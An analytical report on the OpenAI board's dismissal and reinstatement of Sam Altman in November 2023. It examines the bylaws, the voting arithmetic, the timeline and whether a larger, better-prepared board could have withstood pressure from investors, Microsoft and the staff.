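# Could a better-designed board have withstood the pressures on OpenAI in November 2023?

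## The five days in November 2023 and the board that faced them

A nonprofit board controlled OpenAI, the San Francisco company whose chatbot, ChatGPT, had helped set off a rush of investment in artificial intelligence after its release in November 2022. On Friday 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive and a co-founder. Within four days nearly all of OpenAI's staff had threatened to resign, Microsoft had offered to hire them, and investors were pressing for Altman's return. Late on Tuesday 21 November the board agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him gave up their seats.

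Nobody outside the board could vote to overrule the directors, but they still gave way. People still disagree about why. Some think the board was too small, too inexperienced and too poorly prepared, and that a better one would have kept to its decision. Others think employees who can walk out together will defeat any board, however well designed. Some also think a board should not be able to keep such a decision against almost everyone who works at the company. All of these arguments draw on the same few days, and they depend heavily on who sat on the board, what its rules allowed and the order of events.

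### A nonprofit in charge of a business

OpenAI's founders set it up in December 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit corporation. Under the founding certificate, which California's attorney general received with OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), the corporation could not issue stock and had to devote its property permanently to charitable and educational purposes. It therefore had no shareholders who could vote its directors out.

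Building large AI systems costs a great deal of money, so in 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm that could take investment, which went on to raise $13 billion from Microsoft. By 2023 the nonprofit had full governance rights over a holding company, according to a corporate structure map that Fortune (2023) reviewed. Employees and investors held their stakes in this holding company, which owned most of the operating company, OpenAI Global, LLC. Microsoft held a minority stake in the operating company, which was "capped-profit", meaning that investors' earnings from it were limited. Ownership therefore lay mostly with people who had no say in how the directors voted.

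Those people had accepted terms that put OpenAI's mission ahead of their returns. The contract for the holding company, OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), opens with a notice that the duty to the mission takes precedence over any obligation to make a profit, and that the company may never make one. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, had said that all investors and employees of the for-profit arm signed agreements putting the mission first, even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake. The directors had a duty to that mission, which was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI able to do most of the intellectual work people do) benefits all of humanity, but no duty to protect the value of anyone's shares.

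Microsoft had invested billions in OpenAI but had no seat on the board, according to WABE's *How OpenAI's origins explain the Sam Altman drama*. Shareholders in an ordinary company can vote out board members if they think the board has made a bad decision, but OpenAI's investors could not, as Fortune (2023) noted during the crisis. In *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, a law-journal article on AI start-ups, Fan and Nguyen connect the pairing of a nonprofit with a for-profit to the later friction on the board.

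The Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine, however, argued on the Monday of the crisis that the $13 billion had in effect given Microsoft control, a point that Fortune (2023) took up the next day. His claim was about the influence of money, which is separate from the board's formal power, meaning what the bylaws and the law allow a board to do. Under those rules, the nonprofit's directors held all the votes and Microsoft had none.

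### Four signatures out of six

Six people sat on the board in November 2023, which the BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos* called an unusually small number for a company reportedly worth $80 billion. Three ran OpenAI: Altman, Brockman (who also chaired the board) and Sutskever. The other three were outsiders. Adam D'Angelo was chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur who had joined the board in 2018, and Helen Toner worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research institute. None of the outsiders held equity in OpenAI.

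Dismissing anybody took four of the six votes, so the three outsiders needed at least one executive to join them, and Sutskever did. Much of what the public knows about this comes from *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit that OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk brought against the company and its leaders, which went to trial in 2026. Field's report on the trial for The Verge, *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, describes a document that D'Angelo, McCauley, Sutskever and Toner signed on Thursday 16 November. It ended Altman's employment and named a temporary successor. Altman and Brockman did not sign it.

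Four directors could do this without telling the other two because of an odd feature of the January 2016 bylaws. The directors were both the board and the corporation's only "members", the body that elects and removes directors where there are no shareholders to do it. To act as a board, they had to either hold a meeting, with at least 48 hours' notice to every director by telephone or electronic message, or all consent in writing. As members, a bare majority of them could act by signing a written consent, without a meeting or notice to the rest, and could remove any director this way, with or without cause.

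Together, these rules let four of the six directors remove Altman and Brockman quickly and without telling either man beforehand. The four could first sign as members to take both men off the board. They would then be the whole board, so their signatures would satisfy the rule that everyone must consent, and they could dismiss the chief executive, whom the bylaws class as an officer the board can remove at any time.

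The 2016 text must have been amended by 2023, because it limits the board to seven directors and OpenAI had nine at the start of that year. But the majority rule seems to have survived. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) reported that David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified for Musk's side at the trial, also concluded that the earlier rules required only a simple majority of the nonprofit board to dismiss the chief executive.

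The board had shrunk from nine members to six because nobody replaced the three directors who left during 2023, who were Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn; Shivon Zilis, a venture capitalist; and Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman. Zilis left after Musk, with whom she had ties, launched the rival laboratory xAI. Filling a seat took a majority vote of the directors, so a board of three executives and three outsiders could easily deadlock. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argued that it did, in a comment that Willison (2023) reprinted on his blog. If Altman had managed to expel Toner, the executives would have outnumbered the outsiders by three to two and could then have appointed directors who agreed with them.

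Gwern inferred motives from arithmetic, but later testimony fits the inference in part. *‘I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me’* reports Brockman's testimony in court that he had supported removing Toner, and had also wanted D'Angelo to leave or at least step back from some decisions after Quora launched a competing chatbot. In the *Videotaped Deposition of Ilya Sutskever*, from October 2025, Sutskever said that he too had at one point expressed support for removing Toner or asking her to go, and had discussed the matter with Altman. So the directors were already contesting one another's seats before anyone voted on Altman's job, and Sutskever, who had sided with Altman over Toner, later gave the fourth signature against him.

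### From Friday to Wednesday

Altman learned of his dismissal on a video call at about noon, Pacific time, on Friday 17 November, minutes before it took effect. In its public statement, OpenAI (2023) gave one reason, that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and no example. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive, and the directors expected "a seamless transition". They announced that Brockman would step down as chairman but keep his job. According to Lopatto's running log of the trial in The Verge, Brockman later testified that he had heard of his removal from the board in an eight-minute call and had received no explanation.

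He resigned the same day. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023), citing The Information, reported that three senior researchers had also resigned by that evening, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki. Microsoft had received little notice of the dismissal, and other investors apparently none. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, immediately began working to get Altman back, according to reports summarised by Fortune (2023).

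On Saturday 18 November investors began campaigning for Altman's return, and by that evening Fortune (2023) was reporting that he might be about to be reinstated. The directors were talking to him and, according to press accounts, agreed in principle to resign and let him return, but then let a deadline pass. Altman complained in a text message that the directors had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back". If this is right, the board came close to reversing itself on the second day, before Microsoft had made any public offer to the staff. The evidence is thin, though, because it comes from unnamed sources and from Altman, who was negotiating against the board.

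Talks continued at OpenAI's offices on Sunday 19 November, with Nadella mediating. The two sides disagreed over who would sit on the board afterwards. Altman wanted every director who had voted against him to leave. D'Angelo sought a combination of old and new directors that his colleagues could accept, and Altman texted Murati that he and Nadella had turned down one such proposal. Murati had switched to Altman's side and was trying to rehire him. The directors then issued a second statement saying they stood firmly by their decision, which Murati refused to sign.

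The board needed a chief executive who would accept the dismissal as settled. According to press reports, two technology executives turned the post down, and Dario Amodei, who runs the rival company Anthropic, declined to discuss a possible merger of the two firms. Overnight from Sunday to Monday, the board appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, as the second interim chief executive in three days. Dozens of employees announced their resignations in response. Shear himself threatened to resign unless the directors produced evidence of wrongdoing by Altman, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

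On Monday 20 November Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there, and Nadella offered jobs to every OpenAI employee. The staff then published a letter to the board, with Murati's name first among the signatories. They wrote that the way the directors had removed Altman and Brockman had damaged the company and its mission. They threatened to quit and join the new Microsoft team unless the directors resigned and reinstated both men.

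Counts of the signatures vary by time and source. On 20 November, Fortune reported that more than 700 of roughly 750 employees had signed, or about 93%. A later and widely repeated count is 745 of 770, or about 97%, while Field, writing in 2026, gives "more than 750". These differences do not affect any argument about the crisis.

One of the signatures was Sutskever's. He apologised publicly for his part in the dismissal and, as Fortune (2026) reported, told the court in 2026 that he had signed to keep the company from being destroyed. The board was no longer unanimous, but D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner had all signed the dismissal and were still a majority. Under the 2016 rules, three votes out of four would have been enough to pass a resolution at a meeting or to remove Sutskever from the board. Reversing the dismissal also needed a majority, so under the bylaws the three of them could have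 refused indefinitely.

Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return as chief executive with "a new initial board" of three (Axios, *Sam Altman to return as OpenAI CEO*, 2023): Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, as chair; Larry Summers, the former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, whom the parties kept on to give the old board some representation. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. The new board's main task was to choose a larger one of up to nine people.

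The old directors won some concessions in return for their agreement. Neither Altman nor Brockman regained a board seat as part of the deal, Altman accepted an inquiry into his conduct, and D'Angelo stayed on the board even though Altman had demanded that all his opponents leave. The directors won nothing on the central question of who would run OpenAI. Altman and Taylor confirmed the arrangement in messages to staff on 29 November, adding that Microsoft would send a non-voting observer to board meetings and that a board committee would oversee an independent review. Altman also wrote that the company had not lost a single employee; Pachocki and the two researchers who had resigned with him were back.

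By then the directors had faced three pressures, which became public one after another. The investors' campaign was under way on Saturday. On Monday Microsoft offered to hire the staff, and later that day employees threatened to resign en masse in a letter that named Microsoft as the place they would go. Microsoft added to the pressure both as an investor that wanted Altman back and as a business partner with jobs to offer.

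The order of events was less clear behind the scenes. Resignations had begun on Friday, and staff were already preparing their letter when Altman and Murati exchanged texts from Sunday evening into Monday morning. Altman asked whether it was time to send the letter to the board, and Murati answered that it "wouldn't matter" because the directors did not care if everyone quit. She was wrong about at least two of the four directors. The directors reaffirmed their decision on Sunday, after a day and a half of pressure from investors and their own executives, but abandoned it within two days of the hiring offer and the letter. This timing makes Monday's events the more likely cause of the reversal, but it does not show whether the offer or the letter mattered more, and the investors were still applying pressure.

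### What counts as holding

In this report, a board "holds" if it keeps a decision in force until the pressure against that decision ends, and the organisation still functions. Other definitions are possible, and the choice affects the answer. By this one, OpenAI's board did not hold, because its dismissal of Sam Altman was reversed after about four and a half days, while the pressure was still at its height.

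The requirement of a working organisation matters because the directors could have stood by their decision and let the staff leave. Sutskever described a meeting after the dismissal at which executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with the mission. In his recollection, Toner replied that it would be consistent with the mission, and put it more directly than that. Sutskever thought she could be right in some extreme circumstances, but not in these. A board that acted on her answer would have upheld the dismissal and lost the staff. That outcome needs its own name, "holding but losing the company", because a person could reasonably admire it and still deny that it shows what a well-designed board can do.

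The claim that a different board would have withstood the pressure is a counterfactual. Testing it means changing one feature of the board while leaving the staff, Microsoft, the investors and Altman as they were, then asking whether the directors would still have voted to dismiss him and, if so, whether the dismissal would have lasted.

Before asking whether a different board's decision would have lasted, we need to ask whether that board would have made the same decision. Suppose Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd had still held the seats they left empty. The board would have had nine members, and the four who signed on 16 November would have needed one more vote for a majority. If none of the three had given it, Altman would have kept his job and there would have been no crisis. Some people would call that a good result, but it would not show whether a board of nine can withstand a revolt, because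 the board would never have faced one.

There is a little evidence of how one of the three, Hurd, might have voted. In his message of 29 November, Altman thanked Hurd, along with Taylor and Summers, for putting his life on hold to help during the crisis. This suggests that Hurd was not hostile to Altman's return, but he might have taken a different view a week earlier, with the complaints about Altman in front of him and no staff revolt to end. Even if Hurd or one of the others had supplied the fifth vote, it is unclear whether the dismissal would have lasted. The five directors would still have received the staff's letter on the Monday, and anyone who thinks the dismissal would have lasted has to explain what the extra director could have said or done to keep people from signing it.

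The chance that a redesigned board permanently removes the chief executive is the chance that it votes to dismiss him times the chance that the dismissal then lasts. A reform that doubles one of these chances and halves the other does not change the chance of permanent removal.

This worry has practical consequences, because the features of a board that bear on one question often bear on the other. The lack of warning is an example. If the directors had told all six members of the board, Microsoft and the senior executives what they were considering, the news would have been less of a shock on the Friday, and some of those people might have stood by the decision. But Altman would also have known. Sutskever sent his 52-page memo of complaints only to the three outside directors. When a lawyer asked why he had kept it from Altman, he said he felt that Altman, had he known of the discussions,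 "would just find a way to make them disappear". Sutskever may have misjudged Altman, but anyone who proposes that the board should have consulted more widely has to judge whether there would still have been a vote.

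## The case that a better-designed board would have held

Within weeks of Altman's return, lawyers, business-school researchers and associations of company directors began publishing accounts of what the board did wrong. Most broadly agreed that OpenAI's rules gave the directors enough authority, but that there were too few of them, they had the wrong experience, and they had planned very little beyond the vote. If that is right, the board partly caused the revolt, and a board built and run differently would have faced a weaker revolt or been better able to wait it out.

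### What the specialists blamed

Lawyers at Foley & Lardner, an American firm, gave the fullest diagnosis. They thought six directors was a small number for a business valued at $86 billion, which would have placed it among the world's 200 largest public companies. None of the six had deep experience of governing a company or even a nonprofit, and none represented investors. The lawyers also criticised the directors for seeming to expect that they could dismiss Altman, publish a short statement and carry on.

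In *OpenAI's Crisis Is Yet Another Wake-Up Call*, governance scholars writing for the business school publication INSEAD Knowledge agreed that the board lacked experience. They noted that nobody had replaced the three directors who left in 2023, and that the board had too few senior business people who understood Microsoft. But they put much of the blame on the founders, who had probably chosen the board and then fell out with one another while sitting on it. In their view, the outside directors had signed up to oversee a simple nonprofit and ended up responsible for something much stranger. That fits McCauley, who joined in 2018, but not Toner, who according to Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board* joined in late 2021, two years after OpenAI created its for-profit arm.

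Directors' associations drew similar lessons. In *The OpenAI saga*, GUBERNA, the Belgian institute for directors, asked whether the board knew enough about finance and governance. In *Lessons in governance from OpenAI*, NEDonBoard, a British body for non-executive directors, wanted a larger board and more contact with staff. These two articles deserve less weight than the others because both got basic facts about the board wrong. GUBERNA counted five directors and said that D'Angelo left, and NEDonBoard counted four, the number left after the dismissal. In *OpenAI and open wounds*, written later for New Zealand's Institute of Directors, Beatson (2025) faulted the board for giving no notice and hardly consulting investors or executives.

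None of these writers tested whether their advice would have changed the result. The Foley & Lardner lawyers acknowledged this, warning that it would be "too easy to speculate" that another board would have done better. To predict whether the reforms would have helped, we need to ask how each would have worked and whether it would have influenced the investors, Microsoft or the staff.

### More directors

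A larger board could have helped in two ways. Patricia Lenkov, who recruits directors, said in *3 problems with the new OpenAI board* (MacLellan, 2023) that boards need several voices to supply counterarguments and reduce groupthink. She was talking about the three-person board that followed the crisis, but her point also applies to the one before it. A director with no part in the quarrel might have asked what the board would do if the staff refused to accept the decision. A larger majority would also have been harder to dismiss as a clique, mainly for investors, especially if it had included people they already trusted.

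This reform is less helpful than it sounds, because filling only one of the three empty seats would not have changed the number of votes needed for the dismissal. Hoffman and Zilis left in March 2023 and Hurd had gone by mid-July, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Loses Director With Exit of Republican Hopeful Hurd* (2023). Those departures reduced the board first to seven members and then to six, and the four directors who signed the dismissal were a majority of either. With two or three of the seats filled, making a board of eight or nine, the dismissal would have needed five votes and would have failed unless a new director supported it.

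Sutskever's account suggests that a full board would have stopped Altman's removal. In sworn testimony reproduced in *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he said he had been considering the removal for at least a year but that it "was not feasible" earlier. He had been waiting for a majority that was "not obviously friendly with Sam", and a run of departures produced one. An earlier attempt may also have failed. Willison, in *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding*, quoted a New York Times report that a senior scientist and other researchers had unsuccessfully asked the board to push Altman out before they left in 2021 to form Anthropic. The newspaper relied on three unnamed people, so this is weaker evidence than the testimony, but it supports the same conclusion.

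A fifth vote to dismiss Altman was still possible. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reported that Zilis testified in 2026 to "a couple of instances" in which she raised concerns about Altman internally. This doesn't show that she would have voted to dismiss him, but it means we can't simply assume she would have opposed it.

If the four had found that fifth vote, how long the dismissal lasted would have depended partly on how many directors had to change their minds to reverse it. The real board had four members after it removed Altman and Brockman, and all four had voted for the dismissal, so three had to switch to form a majority for reversing it. A board of nine that split five to four would have had seven members after removing the same two men, including two who had opposed the dismissal from the start. Reversing it would have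 taken four votes, so only two directors would have had to switch. Sutskever did switch on the Monday, so only one more director would have been needed.

| Board and vote | Directors left after Altman and Brockman go | Votes needed to reverse | Directors who must switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six seats, 4–2 (actual) | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Nine seats, 5–4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Nine seats, 6–3 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Nine seats, 7–2 | 7 | 4 | 4 |

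These figures assume that every director votes, that a simple majority decides, and that all directors are equally likely to switch, though in fact some were more likely to switch than others. Even so, they show that adding directors makes a dismissal harder to reverse only if nearly all the new directors support it. If a full board had dismissed Altman by one vote, its decision would have been easier to reverse than the real board's.

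A larger board would also have had practical problems. The four directors would have needed a fifth vote, and anyone they asked could have refused and warned Altman. The board had to answer several offers and deadlines over one weekend, and a larger group takes longer to agree on each step. The directors who lost the vote would have stayed on the board, heard its plans and perhaps negotiated on Altman's side. A supporter of larger boards could reply that a decision that can't survive discussion by nine people is probably a bad one. That is a good argument for consulting more people to stop weak decisions, but it doesn't show that a larger board's decisions would last.

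It is also unclear who would have filled the seats. The directors chose their own colleagues, which The Star's *Few ways to force OpenAI governance changes* (2023) described as very common among nonprofits, and they were deadlocked. A requirement to fill vacancies would therefore have needed a procedure for when the directors disagreed. GUBERNA recommended a formal process for selecting directors, based on regular checks of what skills the board lacks. OpenAI's practice seems to have been looser. Loeber infers that Holden Karnofsky picked Toner to take over his seat. Semafor's *Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI's board* (2023) reported that Altman had helped create one of the vacancies by insisting that Hoffman leave, although Hoffman publicly cited a conflict of interest.

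### Preventing a dismissal and making it last

A full board, then, would most likely have kept Altman in his job throughout, so it would not have had to withstand the pressures that followed his firing.

Many of the specialists were mostly asking how OpenAI could have avoided the crisis. The INSEAD scholars describe good governance as a way to reduce surprises as well as overcome them. They suggest that a better-structured board might have raised the alarm earlier, possibly by resigning, or given the founders better guidance. In *The Real Lessons of OpenAI Are About Talent*, the management adviser Charan likewise urges boards to settle disputes with a chief executive or key staff long before they become explosive. A board of nine might have persuaded Altman to accept an independent chair and stricter reporting to the directors, which would have given OpenAI more oversight without a revolt.

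But a chief executive has more reason to accept conditions like these if he thinks the board might otherwise dismiss him. Before departures changed the board's majority, Sutskever had thought it could not dismiss Altman. If Altman thought so too, a full board would have had little to bargain with. The directors who had lost confidence in Altman would also have seen his staying on as the failure they were trying to avoid. In their view, a board that prevented the dismissal would not have withstood the pressure from investors and staff, because it would have given them the outcome they wanted before they applied any pressure.

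Seats for investors raise the same problem more sharply. Foley & Lardner, INSEAD and GUBERNA all regretted that nobody on the board represented OpenAI's financial backers. Ann Lipton, a law professor at Tulane University, told Bloomberg Law that nobody would now invest in the for-profit side of such a company without more power to oversee it. A director from Microsoft could have warned the others how the company would react, and might have calmed other investors afterwards. But that director would probably also have voted against the dismissal. Fortune pointed out during the crisis that the board was in a stronger position because investors could not vote directors out. Board seats would have reduced the outside pressure from investors by letting them apply it as directors.

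### Experience of what?

GUBERNA and NEDonBoard thought the directors who dismissed Altman were too technical. But a week after the crisis, Greg Lau, another adviser quoted by MacLellan, said the new board needed more people who really understood AI.

The old board did not lack technical knowledge. Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist, D'Angelo had been Facebook's chief technology officer, and Brockman had held the same post at the payments company Stripe. McCauley had worked in robotics, and Toner was a researcher on AI policy. Foley & Lardner thought this group might have been well equipped to judge when OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence. More expertise of this kind probably would not have helped, because the investors, Microsoft and the staff were not disputing a technical judgement. Its most plausible benefit is that researchers might have trusted a decision endorsed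 by a great scientist, but Sutskever endorsed this one and three senior researchers still resigned the same day.

The board also had business experience, as D'Angelo had co-founded Quora and ran it. But the directors may have lacked experience of removing a powerful chief executive who did not want to go. Sutskever later testified that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced "in board matters".

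A director who had been through such a removal might have chosen a later date. OpenAI was preparing a tender offer, an arranged sale in which outside investors would buy shares from employees, and the dismissal derailed it. Foley & Lardner concluded that Altman's power was at its peak then, because the staff were about to sell shares that they otherwise could not. If the board had waited until the sale closed, employees would have had less to lose from his departure. This is the most convincing way experience could have weakened the staff's revolt. But waiting was risky, because Altman and Brockman had been discussing the removal of other directors, and the four directors could not be sure of still having a majority after the sale.

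Experience of running a large company might have helped more with Microsoft. A director whom Nadella knew and trusted could have called him a day earlier, explained the decision and asked for a public statement of support. Nadella might have agreed, or he might have called Altman. Either way, Microsoft would still have wanted to keep working with the people who built OpenAI's models.

OpenAI took the specialists' advice when it rebuilt the board. Taylor had chaired Twitter's board through its contentious sale to Musk. The directors appointed in March 2024 included Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who sat on Pfizer's board and had served on those of Facebook and Procter & Gamble, and Fidji Simo, who ran the grocery-delivery company Instacart, according to Fortune (2024). These choices suggest that the people rebuilding the board accepted the diagnosis, but they aren't evidence that it was correct, because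 none of these directors was on the board in November 2023 to try to make the dismissal last.

### Direct contact with senior staff

Toner testified in 2026 that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026). She presented this as one example of a wider pattern of management leaving the board uninformed. An uninformed board has trouble judging its chief executive and how the staff feel about him.

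Regular private meetings between outside directors and senior employees could have addressed both problems, as could a trusted channel for whistleblowers, which Beatson recommended. With enough contact, the directors might have learned before the vote that most of the company would side with Altman. They could then have waited, prepared a case for the staff or looked for another remedy. Routine contact would also have made a director's conversations with an executive in November less conspicuous.

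The board did have some direct contact with staff, but it did not help the directors predict how employees would react. Sutskever worked at OpenAI, and he testified that he had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way" about the dismissal. Murati supplied most or all of the screenshots in his memo of complaints, yet she told the court that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification. People who complain about their boss do not necessarily want him to leave, but a director who hears only the complaints can easily assume that they do. To find out what the staff would do, the directors would have had to ask how they would react if Altman left, which is close to announcing the plan. They could have asked more generally how far OpenAI depended on him, and an honest answer would probably have made them more hesitant.

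An independent chair would have helped as part of this reform. GUBERNA describes the chair as a mediator within the board and an important point of contact for shareholders and other interested parties. OpenAI's chair was Brockman, Altman's closest ally among the directors, and the board removed him as chair when it fired Altman. On Friday afternoon the remaining four directors therefore had nobody whose established job was to speak for the board to Microsoft and the investors. An outside chair who had dealt with Nadella for years could at least have started that conversation.

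### Independent lawyers and other advisers

The law firm Foley & Lardner, which has an interest in recommending lawyers, argued that even very experienced directors may see a few dozen crises or major transactions in a career, while specialist advisers see dozens every year. Such advisers help a board think beyond the immediate consequences of a decision. They can plan the announcement, predict who will object and prepare replies. The firm also noted that Delaware courts look favourably on boards that consult competent, independent advisers.

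After the dismissal, independent lawyers would have been most useful in dealing with the investors. On the Saturday, Fortune relayed a Forbes report that investors planned to join Microsoft in threatening to sue and to withhold computing resources. Lawyers working only for the directors could have told them how seriously to take these threats. The Star reported that the nonprofit's full control over the business made it harder for investors to sue over the dismissal. According to Fortune, Toner later accused the company of using an "intimidation tactic" to get her to restore Altman. A director under that kind of pressure needs advice from someone who does not work for management.

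Independent advice would not necessarily have made the board more resolute. Foley & Lardner itself doubted that the law allowed the directors to put humanity's interests first to the exclusion of investors and employees. A cautious lawyer who shared those doubts might have urged the directors to settle sooner.

The directors may also have had legal advice already. *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say* (Atkins, 2026) reports that testimony at the 2026 trial accused the board of following bad legal advice when it dismissed Altman, though experts in the article thought poor governance was the more likely cause. If the testimony is right, the board needed better lawyers, and a rule requiring it to consult lawyers would not have helped.

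The larger difficulty is that lawyers help most against pressure from investors, which the board was already best able to resist. The directors reaffirmed their decision on Sunday, when the investors' campaign was well under way, and gave in only after Microsoft's offer of jobs and the staff's letter. Good lawyers could have checked what OpenAI's contracts required Microsoft to supply, but they could not have stopped Microsoft from offering jobs or made anyone stay.

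### A successor who had agreed to serve

Agreeing on a successor in advance is the most promising reform because it affects all three pressures. With a willing chief executive in place on Friday, the staff would have heard someone inside the company defend the decision and explain what would happen next. Microsoft and the investors could have dealt with someone other than Altman, and the directors would not have spent the weekend looking for candidates. Lenkov told MacLellan that OpenAI needed a second and a third plan in case it lost one crucial person. *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* called it highly unusual for directors to dismiss a chief executive without arranging an orderly succession.

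The board lacked a successor who supported the dismissal and whom the staff would follow. It had picked Murati by Thursday, but she did not share the directors' view that Altman had to go. She testified that she feared the company would "completely" blow up, and by Sunday she was working to bring Altman back. Her replacement, Shear, had no history at OpenAI and threatened to resign.

A better-prepared board could have asked Murati directly whether she would defend the decision in public. If she had said no, the directors would have learned on Thursday what they instead learned over the weekend, and they might have postponed the vote. If she had told Altman, there might have been no vote at all. Pachocki, the director of research, resigned within hours of the dismissal, so he was not a likely candidate for interim chief executive either. The board could have recruited an outsider in secret,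 but that person would have arrived as a stranger, much as Shear did.

A year or more before the crisis, OpenAI's directors could have openly drawn up a plan for the sudden loss of their chief executive, which would have avoided the need for secrecy. Boards routinely make such plans, and Altman could hardly have objected. But he would have helped to write it and would probably have favoured somebody he trusted. A person who agrees to step in if the chief executive falls ill has not agreed to take the board's side against him. Lenkov's advice shows the difference, as she said in the same interview that the new board should "communicate their unequivocal support for Sam Altman".

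### All the reforms at once

A supporter of this position can fairly argue that the reforms were meant to work together, even if each looks limited alone. In a scenario with all of them in place, seven of nine directors vote to dismiss Altman after the share sale has closed. An independent chair calls Nadella on Thursday evening. On Friday a respected insider takes over, having already agreed to defend the decision, and the directors' own lawyers deal with the investors. Some researchers still resign, but the others have a leader asking them to stay. Microsoft has a working partner to protect and less reason to openly offer jobs to the whole staff.

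On this account, a well-designed board only has to stop the early pressures from producing the later ones, rather than defeat all three at full strength. Without Microsoft's offer, the employees who signed the letter would have needed somewhere else to go, and some might not have signed. This is plausible, and nothing known about the five days rules it out.

These preparations would have been difficult, though. They would have involved three more directors, a successor, several lawyers and the head of Microsoft, any of whom could have warned Altman. The directors could have avoided some of this risk by putting the main parts in place openly and early, when nobody was planning a dismissal. But in those years Altman and Brockman were both on the board and had a say in who joined it, who chaired it and who was next in line, so Altman would have been well placed to shape any reforms made openly.

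Two of the board's firmest specialist critics also doubted that its design was the whole explanation. Foley & Lardner's lawyers wrote that they often remind themselves not to confuse legal control with actual power. They thought Altman had the actual power because more than 90% of the staff would follow him. Charan included the composition and oversight of the board among his lessons, but he put the employees' rare skills first. Employees could leave whenever they liked, ruin OpenAI by leaving and start a competitor, and they would have had the same power under a board of nine.

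## The case that employees' power to leave defeats any board

Foley & Lardner's lawyers and Charan saw the staff's power as a limit on what a good board could achieve. Other writers think it explains the whole outcome. They argue that when a company's value lies in its people, the board's formal power depends on those people's willingness to stay, because a board that dismisses a chief executive can't make anyone work for the successor. If they are right, a better-designed board might have made the five days less chaotic, but it would still have had to take Altman back or lose the company.

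People who hold this view don't always agree about who defeated the board. A commentary in Fortune (2026), published around the end of the *Musk v. Altman* trial, says that Microsoft and seven hundred employees reversed the dismissal, and concludes that "the capital won". But most of those employees supplied labour, and the investors who supplied only money had been pressing the board since Saturday without success. Any explanation has to account for why the staff and the investors were on the same side.

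### Why the people a company can't lose also want its profits

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, an unsigned 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, offers an answer. It takes its title from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who used "amoral drift" for the tendency of public companies to drop their social commitments over time. In their account, shareholders cause the drift. If a bidder offers to buy a clean company and raise its profits by polluting, each small shareholder knows that his own shares will hardly affect the result, so he sells even if he would prefer the company to stay clean. Directors who want to keep control anticipate this and pollute first. Hart and Zingales suggest remedies that take power from ordinary shareholders, for example by giving it to a board like that of a charitable foundation.

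OpenAI already had a board of this kind, but the Law Review article argues that it protected the mission against the wrong people. An AI company needs a lot of computing power and researchers who can build large models. Both are scarce, so those who supply them can charge a high price. A young company usually can't pay that price in cash, and banks are reluctant to lend to a business that may never repay them, so it pays with a share of its future profits. Its researchers and its main supplier of computing power become "superstakeholders", who are essential to the company and also hold a large stake in its profits.

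Owning shares tends to make employees more willing to take risks. An employee who lives on a salary tends to prefer a cautious company, because she could lose her job if a risky strategy failed and would gain little if it succeeded. An employee with shares gets part of the gain. AI researchers also have less reason than most workers to fear a failure, since other companies would quickly hire them. Ordinary shareholders may want the same risks, but they can only vote, sue or sell, while employees and suppliers can stop the work.

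OpenAI's employees had a lot of money at stake. Their share sale valued the company at $80 billion when it closed in February 2024, up from $29 billion a year earlier. During the crisis, according to the chapter, outside investors were pulling out of such sales and considering valuing the shares at zero. Microsoft had its own reasons to want Altman back. It was an investor, its share price fell on the news of his dismissal, and it supplied the computers OpenAI's work depended on. The board had to either give in or risk the whole enterprise.

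This argument makes one claim about employees' power and another about their motive, and the claim about power is easier to defend. Employees with no shares but great loyalty to Altman could have made the same threat to leave. Shares also normally give people a reason to stay, because those who resign may lose the ones they have not yet earned. Shares could give OpenAI's staff a reason to leave only if Altman's dismissal looked likely to make them worthless, or if another employer would replace what the staff lost.

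The Law Review "can only speculate" about what happened, but it suggests that the directors may have misread the staff and Microsoft because they had no shareholders to warn them and were far removed from daily work at the company. If so, the critics who wanted a better-informed board have a point.

### Hiring a company instead of buying it

The Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita had made a related point about Microsoft in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023), less than three weeks after the dismissal. According to Matteo Gatti's review in the law journal Jotwell, Tallarita argued that OpenAI's investors had no formal say in its affairs, but Microsoft could hire Altman and his colleagues, which was close to buying OpenAI without paying its shareholders. Whatever rules a company adopts to tie itself to a mission, a competitor can still employ its people "free from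 these constraints".

Stricter rules would also make it harder to raise money. Tallarita expects that even if someone wrote a contract that fully prevented a company from pursuing profit, investors would prefer rivals with vaguer commitments. The company bound by the contract would then have less money for researchers and computers, which would give its staff even more reason to leave.

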